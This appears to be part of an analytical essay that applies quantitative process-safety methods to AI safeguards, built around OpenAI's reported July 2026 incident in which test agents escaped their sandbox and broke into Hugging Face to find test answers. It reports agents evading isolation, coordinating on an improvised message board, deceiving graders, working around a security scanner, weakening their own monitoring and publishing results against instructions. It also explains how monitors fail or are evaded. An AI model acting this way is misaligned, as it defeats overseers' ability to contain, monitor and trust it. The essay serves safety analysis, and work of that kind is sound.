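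### Whether uncertain numbers help

SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues for quantifying AI risk, using an example from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. One adviser had wondered whether anyone should "undertake such a study till we really know how", and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such events. Because the study stated its assumptions, others could correct them. The commission later set a limit of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

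The post also criticises thresholds stated in words, because companies can interpret them differently or quietly revise them when they become inconvenient. A developer that never estimates harm can't tell whether its safeguards reduce it enough.

The comparison with reactors is limited because engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, while attackers change their methods and rarely publish their failures. SaferAI has not yet compared its risk models with real incidents. Anthropic rejected a numerical target for ASL-3 for a similar reason.

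A commenter on the post doubts that the detailed models improve the estimate. The commenter thinks experts who know a new model well would do better to estimate the yearly damage directly than to estimate a dozen factors for someone else to multiply, and adds that the number of attacks might jump instead of rising in proportion. But the commenter still wants experts to explain their forecasts, with a model if necessary, so that others can check them. A developer could collect both direct and model-based estimates and investigate any large difference.

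A more serious danger is that a wrong figure leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. HSE's reviewers found that fuel companies, despite their industry's decades of practice, had calculated low accident rates by multiplying dependent probabilities as if they were independent. In the invented example, the developer could reduce its calculated risk from a hundred times the tolerance to twice the tolerance by changing its figure for the shared share from 1% to 0.01%. If the true share were one in 1,000, proving the lower figure wrong would take thousands of tests.

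Supporters reply that estimates should come with ranges. Suppose the number of attempts in the example could be off by a factor of three, and each RRF by a factor of two. If these are 90% ranges, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for successes is about 0.02 to 0.5 a year. The central estimate of 0.1 equals the tolerance, so the true rate has an even chance of exceeding it. To be 95% sure of meeting the tolerance, the developer would need a combined RRF of about 50,000. The range still omits the shared cause, which could matter more than the errors it includes.

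Conservative bounds are simpler. If the developer uses the worst value in each of the four ranges, the result is 2.4 successes a year, 24 times the central estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily, but they still prefer using an uncertain model to having none.

Expert elicitation, the structured questioning that SaferAI used, helps where there are no records, but it is slow and the quality of the answers varies. One full scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. One of the nine experts gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was one third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Even when experts agree, they may be wrong because they all have the same blind spot.

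Experts can avoid some of the hardest guesses by making their estimates conditional. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025 what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-level exploits. Under that condition, the median estimate of the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates help a company decide which capability to test for, even if nobody knows how likely the condition is.

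Numbers of this quality are safer as grounds for stopping a release than for permitting one. If even a generous estimate exceeds the tolerance, the developer has a clear reason to wait. If the estimate falls below it, a claim limit like those in British nuclear practice would prevent the developer from relying on an unproven product of RRFs. If that limit capped the combined RRF of all safeguards that could share a weakness at 100, the hypothetical developer would have to plan for ten successful attacks a year. The remaining factor of 100 would have to come from other measures, such as hardening infrastructure so that attacks fail even with the model's help, or withholding the dangerous capability.

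## OpenAI's layers of safeguards after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several layers of safeguards failed together at OpenAI, the American company that develops ChatGPT. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, which pursue a task over many steps on their own. They ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. On 8 July, agents got out of the sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

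### Missing layers and a shared part

OpenAI had five kinds of safeguard that could have prevented the break-in or cut it short:

| Safeguard | State during the July tests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (training a model to behave as intended) | Present | Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour |
| Blocking safeguards used for customers | Off | Testers wanted to measure the models' full ability |
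| Isolation | Present | Relied on a shared internal service |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Not running on these tests | OpenAI had concentrated it on other work |
| Security alerts | Present | Relied on staff to see the danger and stop the tests |

The monitors that read the models' reasoning had a failure probability of 1 on these tests, like the disabled switch at the Buncefield fuel depot. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on its own staff's use of models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Even a small gap in coverage can greatly reduce a monitor's RRF. If a monitor catches 99% of escapes in the work it covers, but covers only 90% of the work in which they occur, it misses 11% of them and its RRF falls from 100 to 9. The RRF falls further if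 escapes are more common in the work it doesn't cover.

Testers had a good reason to leave the blocking safeguards off, since they can't measure how well a model attacks software if it refuses to try. But other safeguards then have to supply the missing risk reduction. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that figure is right, removing them made attempts a hundred times as frequent, and the sandbox would have had to be a hundred times as reliable, or two SILs better, to keep the accident rate the same. A numerical allocation of risk reduction would have shown this before the tests began. OpenAI measured the reduction on the same kind of test that had gone wrong, so it may be smaller elsewhere.

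The choice of tasks raised the number of attempts further. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked. A sandbox that held during thousands of short, solvable tasks would have given little evidence that it would hold during long, unsolved ones.

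Isolation was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but both protections depended on one internal service that supplied software packages. Agents used that service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, so an analyst who credited the two protections separately would have counted one layer twice.

The loss of separation between agents also weakened alignment as a safeguard. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. But if 300 agents each had a 99% chance of refusing, there would still be a 95% chance that at least one went ahead, and it could share its discoveries with the others on a message board. Agents can also drop their objections. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission.

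The layers had failed before. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet through the package service in May, and others took control of the service in June. The company repaired the service on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, but a day later agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The model mainly responsible had trained during the weeks when agents could send each other messages and get online. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights the company's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Unlike a leak in a plant, which doesn't make the gas better at escaping, the earlier failures of isolation thus probably increased the demands on isolation in July.

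### Alerts that did not stop the tests

An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. When the service failed in July, the leaders handling the incident did not understand the message board's significance.

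OpenAI's staff had weeks to respond, so time was not the problem. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

OpenAI commissioned an independent investigation from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but returned twice, the second time for a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps in the data (METR, 2026). But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the observation in May or the alert in June, so the main evidence on why staff let the tests continue is still OpenAI's own review.

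### From three safeguards to four layers

In August, OpenAI based its approach on three safeguards. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security measures limit what a model can reach, and monitoring lets staff detect and respond to what it does. These roughly fit the multiplication rule:

harmful escapes a year = attempts a year × probability that isolation fails × probability that nobody stops the agent in time

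Alignment belongs in the first factor because a well-aligned model rarely tries to escape, which reduces the demands on the other safeguards. A more dependable control loop would reduce the demands on a shutdown valve in the same way.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. How much the company relies on each layer changes as a model moves from research into use. For internal deployment, the table also draws on IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's post.

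| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on more |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training | A sandbox without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, code and company systems that employees open to it | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers let it use | Alignment and system-level safeguards |

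OpenAI restricts what a model in training can access because the model may not yet behave as intended. A model that helps employees needs access to their work, so its sandbox is weaker and other layers have to compensate.

How much they have to make up is a question that only a numerical allocation answers. Suppose the safeguards must provide a combined RRF of 10,000 at every stage. All the figures here are invented:

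| Stage | Alignment | Sandboxing | Blocking | Monitoring | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 200 | 1 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Internal deployment | 20 | 10 | 2 | 25 | 10,000 |
| External deployment | 40 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 10,000 |

When the model moves into internal deployment, the risk reduction from sandboxing falls by a factor of 20. To compensate, alignment has to reduce risk ten times as much as before, and blocking twice as much. A reviewer could ask for evidence of both improvements. If an alignment RRF of 20 means that the model takes at most one in 20 harmful opportunities, the 3/p rule requires 60 representative opportunities without a violation. If the model took one of them, it would have to stay in the sandbox or the company would have to strengthen another layer.

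OpenAI assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. Its *Preparedness Framework* likewise bars deployment of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and requires such safeguards during development too if the model has "Critical" capability. A process engineer would instead state a tolerable frequency for the harm. Without one, two reviewers can agree that alignment matters more in deployment but differ by a factor of a hundred on how good it has to be.

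One advantage of the qualitative scheme is that it doesn't make guesses look like measurements. Another is that some requirements don't need a probability. A ban on live internet access during training, for example, removes a hazard instead of reducing it, much as a stronger vessel would remove the need for a relief valve. But the ban is only as reliable as the equipment that enforces it. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, although OpenAI had been tightening its isolation since July.

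OpenAI's technical report calls for several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. The new design restricts network access at both the sandbox and the surrounding computer cluster, so that one compromised part should not open a route out. But both restrictions can still fail from the same cause, for example if one team configures them from the same mistaken description of the network.

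### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers of the most advanced models produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star". It expects that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

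Reactor operators can use years of records on the same kind of valve, while a record from one AI model may not apply to its successor. This difficulty affects some claims more than others. A developer can't use records from last year's model to show how often the new one will try to escape, but it can test whether a stop command works, whichever model is running.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should test every service that a model could access during training, which would have included the package service. They should keep unalterable transcripts and connect live monitoring to an automatic pause. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. These thresholds are the closest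 the proposal comes to a numerical target, but they measure a reason to distrust the tests rather than the frequency of harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use. The proposed safety case therefore ends before a model is in use, which is when OpenAI relies most on alignment. A case for a sealed training environment can't simply be applied to an employee's computer, where the sandbox can't be credited with the same risk reduction.

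*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Approval alone would not have shown that the monitors were running, but such a rule could have prevented the gap in July if the safety case had to list the safeguards in operation and someone checked the list when the job started.

### What the published times show

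OpenAI has published several figures for its new safeguards, all of them its own:

| Figure | What it measures | What a failure probability would also require |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | From escape to alert in a replay of the July events | Results for escapes the company did not already know about |
| 15 minutes | Time to flag a real escape in September | The number of escapes that raised no alert |
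| 35 seconds | Longest time from a stop instruction to a halt | How often the instruction fails or comes too late |
| About 20% | Computing power for monitoring, as a share of the computing it monitors | The share of escapes that this effort catches |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay produced an alert more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI actually took 11 days to notice the activity that began on 8 July, so an alert after 30 minutes would have been about 500 times faster. Faster detection reduces the chance that a second failure follows before anyone reacts, as in the formula for two-channel signalling computers.

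The replay shows that the monitoring can detect this attack, but it is much weaker evidence about future attacks. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the replayed system included those improvements, the July events were not an independent test of it. The recorded agents also couldn't change their behaviour in response to the monitor.

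Running the model again avoids that last problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the company put a model back into situations where it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. These caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, a footnote explains that the model might not repeat the same action each time. If nothing goes wrong in a run, the reason may therefore be that the model behaved well rather than that the safeguard worked.

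One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. In a plant, a valve that failed to close would count as a failure even if the pressure fell by itself. Likewise, any estimate of the monitor's failure probability would have to include this miss.

The September case is better evidence because nobody had staged it. The monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But a monitor that catches only one escape in 20 has a 5% chance of catching any single escape, so this one success rules out, at 95% confidence, only monitors that catch fewer than that. To show with the same confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 escape in 100, the company would need 300 representative escapes, all detected. It would also need a way to find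 escapes that the monitor missed, which are easy to leave out of the count.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that detection did not automatically stop the run in September, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days.

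OpenAI addresses the delay with Control Room, a central system that must authorise a research job's requests for model output. Once it receives a stop instruction, it cuts off the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, all requests are denied, much as a shutdown valve closes when the power fails. It also doesn't rely on the job to stop itself. Both features make it more independent of the hazard than a stop command inside the job would be.

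The 35-second figure is like a valve's closing time, which doesn't measure how often the valve fails to close. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job. The job's other software may also keep running after the model's output ends, so a halt may not undo what an agent has already done, such as starting a program elsewhere or publishing a password.

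As with a SIL, the figure that matters is the one for the whole chain. Suppose the monitor misses 1 escape in 20, the responders fail to order a stop in time in 1 case in 10, and Control Room fails once in 1,000. These figures are invented. The total is approximately:

0.05 + 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.151

The chain has an RRF of less than 7, and a perfect Control Room would hardly improve it. Decisions also appear to be the weakest part of the chain so far, because staff let the evaluation continue in June and took more than two hours to end the run in September.

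OpenAI has tried to strengthen that link by making a pause the default. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. In June, uncertainty had allowed the evaluation to continue. The company also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. Together with Control Room, these limits add up to about 61 minutes, not counting the time before detection.

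An hour would have been short enough in July, when the agents needed more than a day to get from their escape to Hugging Face, but it may be too long for other kinds of harm. In an earlier case, a model spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox and then posted its results on a public website against instructions. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already seen it and used the method. The results were harmless, but if they had been dangerous, a fast shutdown would not have helped.

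The 20% figure measures only cost, which OpenAI warns varies substantially between kinds of work. Finding the cheapest allocation, as Alijagic does for plant equipment, would also require knowing how much risk reduction the 20% buys and how much the same money would buy if spent on the sandbox. The cost may also matter because it gives researchers a motive to ask for exemptions, and the July incident happened in work that the monitoring didn't cover. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in that incident, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

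### When the hazard can weaken the safeguard

An accident involving an AI model starts with something the model does. Several of the safeguards also depend on the model, so they lack the independence that a protection layer needs.

Monitoring is the clearest example, because it works best when a model's plans appear in its reasoning. Suppose 90% of harmful plans appear there, and the monitor catches 99% of those and half of the rest. It misses about 6% of harmful plans, which is an RRF of 17. If only half of a new model's harmful plans appear in its reasoning, the same monitor misses about 26%, and its RRF drops to 4. This happens even though every test of the monitor on the older model remains correct.

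Training can cause such a change by accident. A model that loses reward whenever it writes down a forbidden plan may learn to omit the plan from its reasoning but still carry it out. The September guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning. This protects the monitor roughly as a separate sensor protects an alarm.

A model can also act against a safeguard directly. In one of the cases that led OpenAI to pause internal use of a model, a security scanner blocked the model, and the model deliberately worked around the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. In July, agents sometimes tried to alter their output or records to deceive the automated grader. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, and saw little sign that agents tried to mislead human reviewers. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened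 their own monitoring.

A valve is no more likely to fail because its failure would let gas escape. But if a model can weaken a monitor, its attempt to escape and the monitor's failure can have the same cause, so their probabilities can't be multiplied. In the Triton attack, the same attacker could also have caused both the hazard and the failure of the safeguard, but that attacker came from outside the system, whereas an AI model can do this itself.

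### Models that guard other models

OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards can keep pace with capabilities. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor is a model that can order Control Room to stop a job. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company also has its strongest models attack their own containment.

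The case for this is strong because people can't check a large, changing network as often or as thoroughly as agents can, and a tester as capable as the contained model is likely to find the same weaknesses. A blind spot shared by the tester and the contained model can even be harmless, since the contained model won't use a way out that it can't see. But when one model checks another's answers, a shared blind spot lets an error through.

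A successful test of a barrier is no longer reliable evidence once models become more capable, because the next model may find a way out that the tester missed. The contained model may also have more time than the tester, or many copies that share what they find, as in July. If the same model designs and tests a barrier, it can repeat a mistaken assumption about the network in the test, just as programmers can repeat their mistakes in their test data.

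The hardest problem is a tester that finds a weakness and doesn't report it. OpenAI's account of the events in July doesn't show this happening, but a clean result would look the same whether the tester found nothing or withheld what it found. A developer could check for this by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the tester reports, which would give a kind of proof test coverage. If the tester reported 95 out of 100, the developer would have some basis for estimating how many real weaknesses remained. That estimate would be too low if the planted weaknesses were easier to find than real ones, or if the tester could tell which ones were planted.

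As with the pressure vessel under attack, it is useful to consider which safeguards would still work if the model opposed them. A training environment without an internet connection, records that nobody can alter, and a stop system outside the model's reach would keep much of their value. Alignment would have failed by assumption, and monitoring would lose at least part of its credit.

As the model gains more access, OpenAI's allocation by stage therefore relies more on the layers that depend most on the model. This is hard to avoid, since isolation makes a model less useful. But it makes evidence of alignment much more important before deployment than during training.

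Outside critics doubt that OpenAI takes this side of the problem seriously enough. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, praises parts of the action plan but objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". It also criticizes the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, unlike METR's report, although OpenAI's accompanying summary quotes some. Prosaic measures such as wider monitoring and a better sandbox would probably have stopped the July attack, but they would do less about a widely used model that has learned to hide its plans. The criticism is therefore stronger for deployment than for training.

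OpenAI has since acknowledged part of this difficulty. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set capability threshold. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. They also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

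Under this proposal, building a more capable model would require one layer of safeguards to be in adequate condition. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published values for this measure come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
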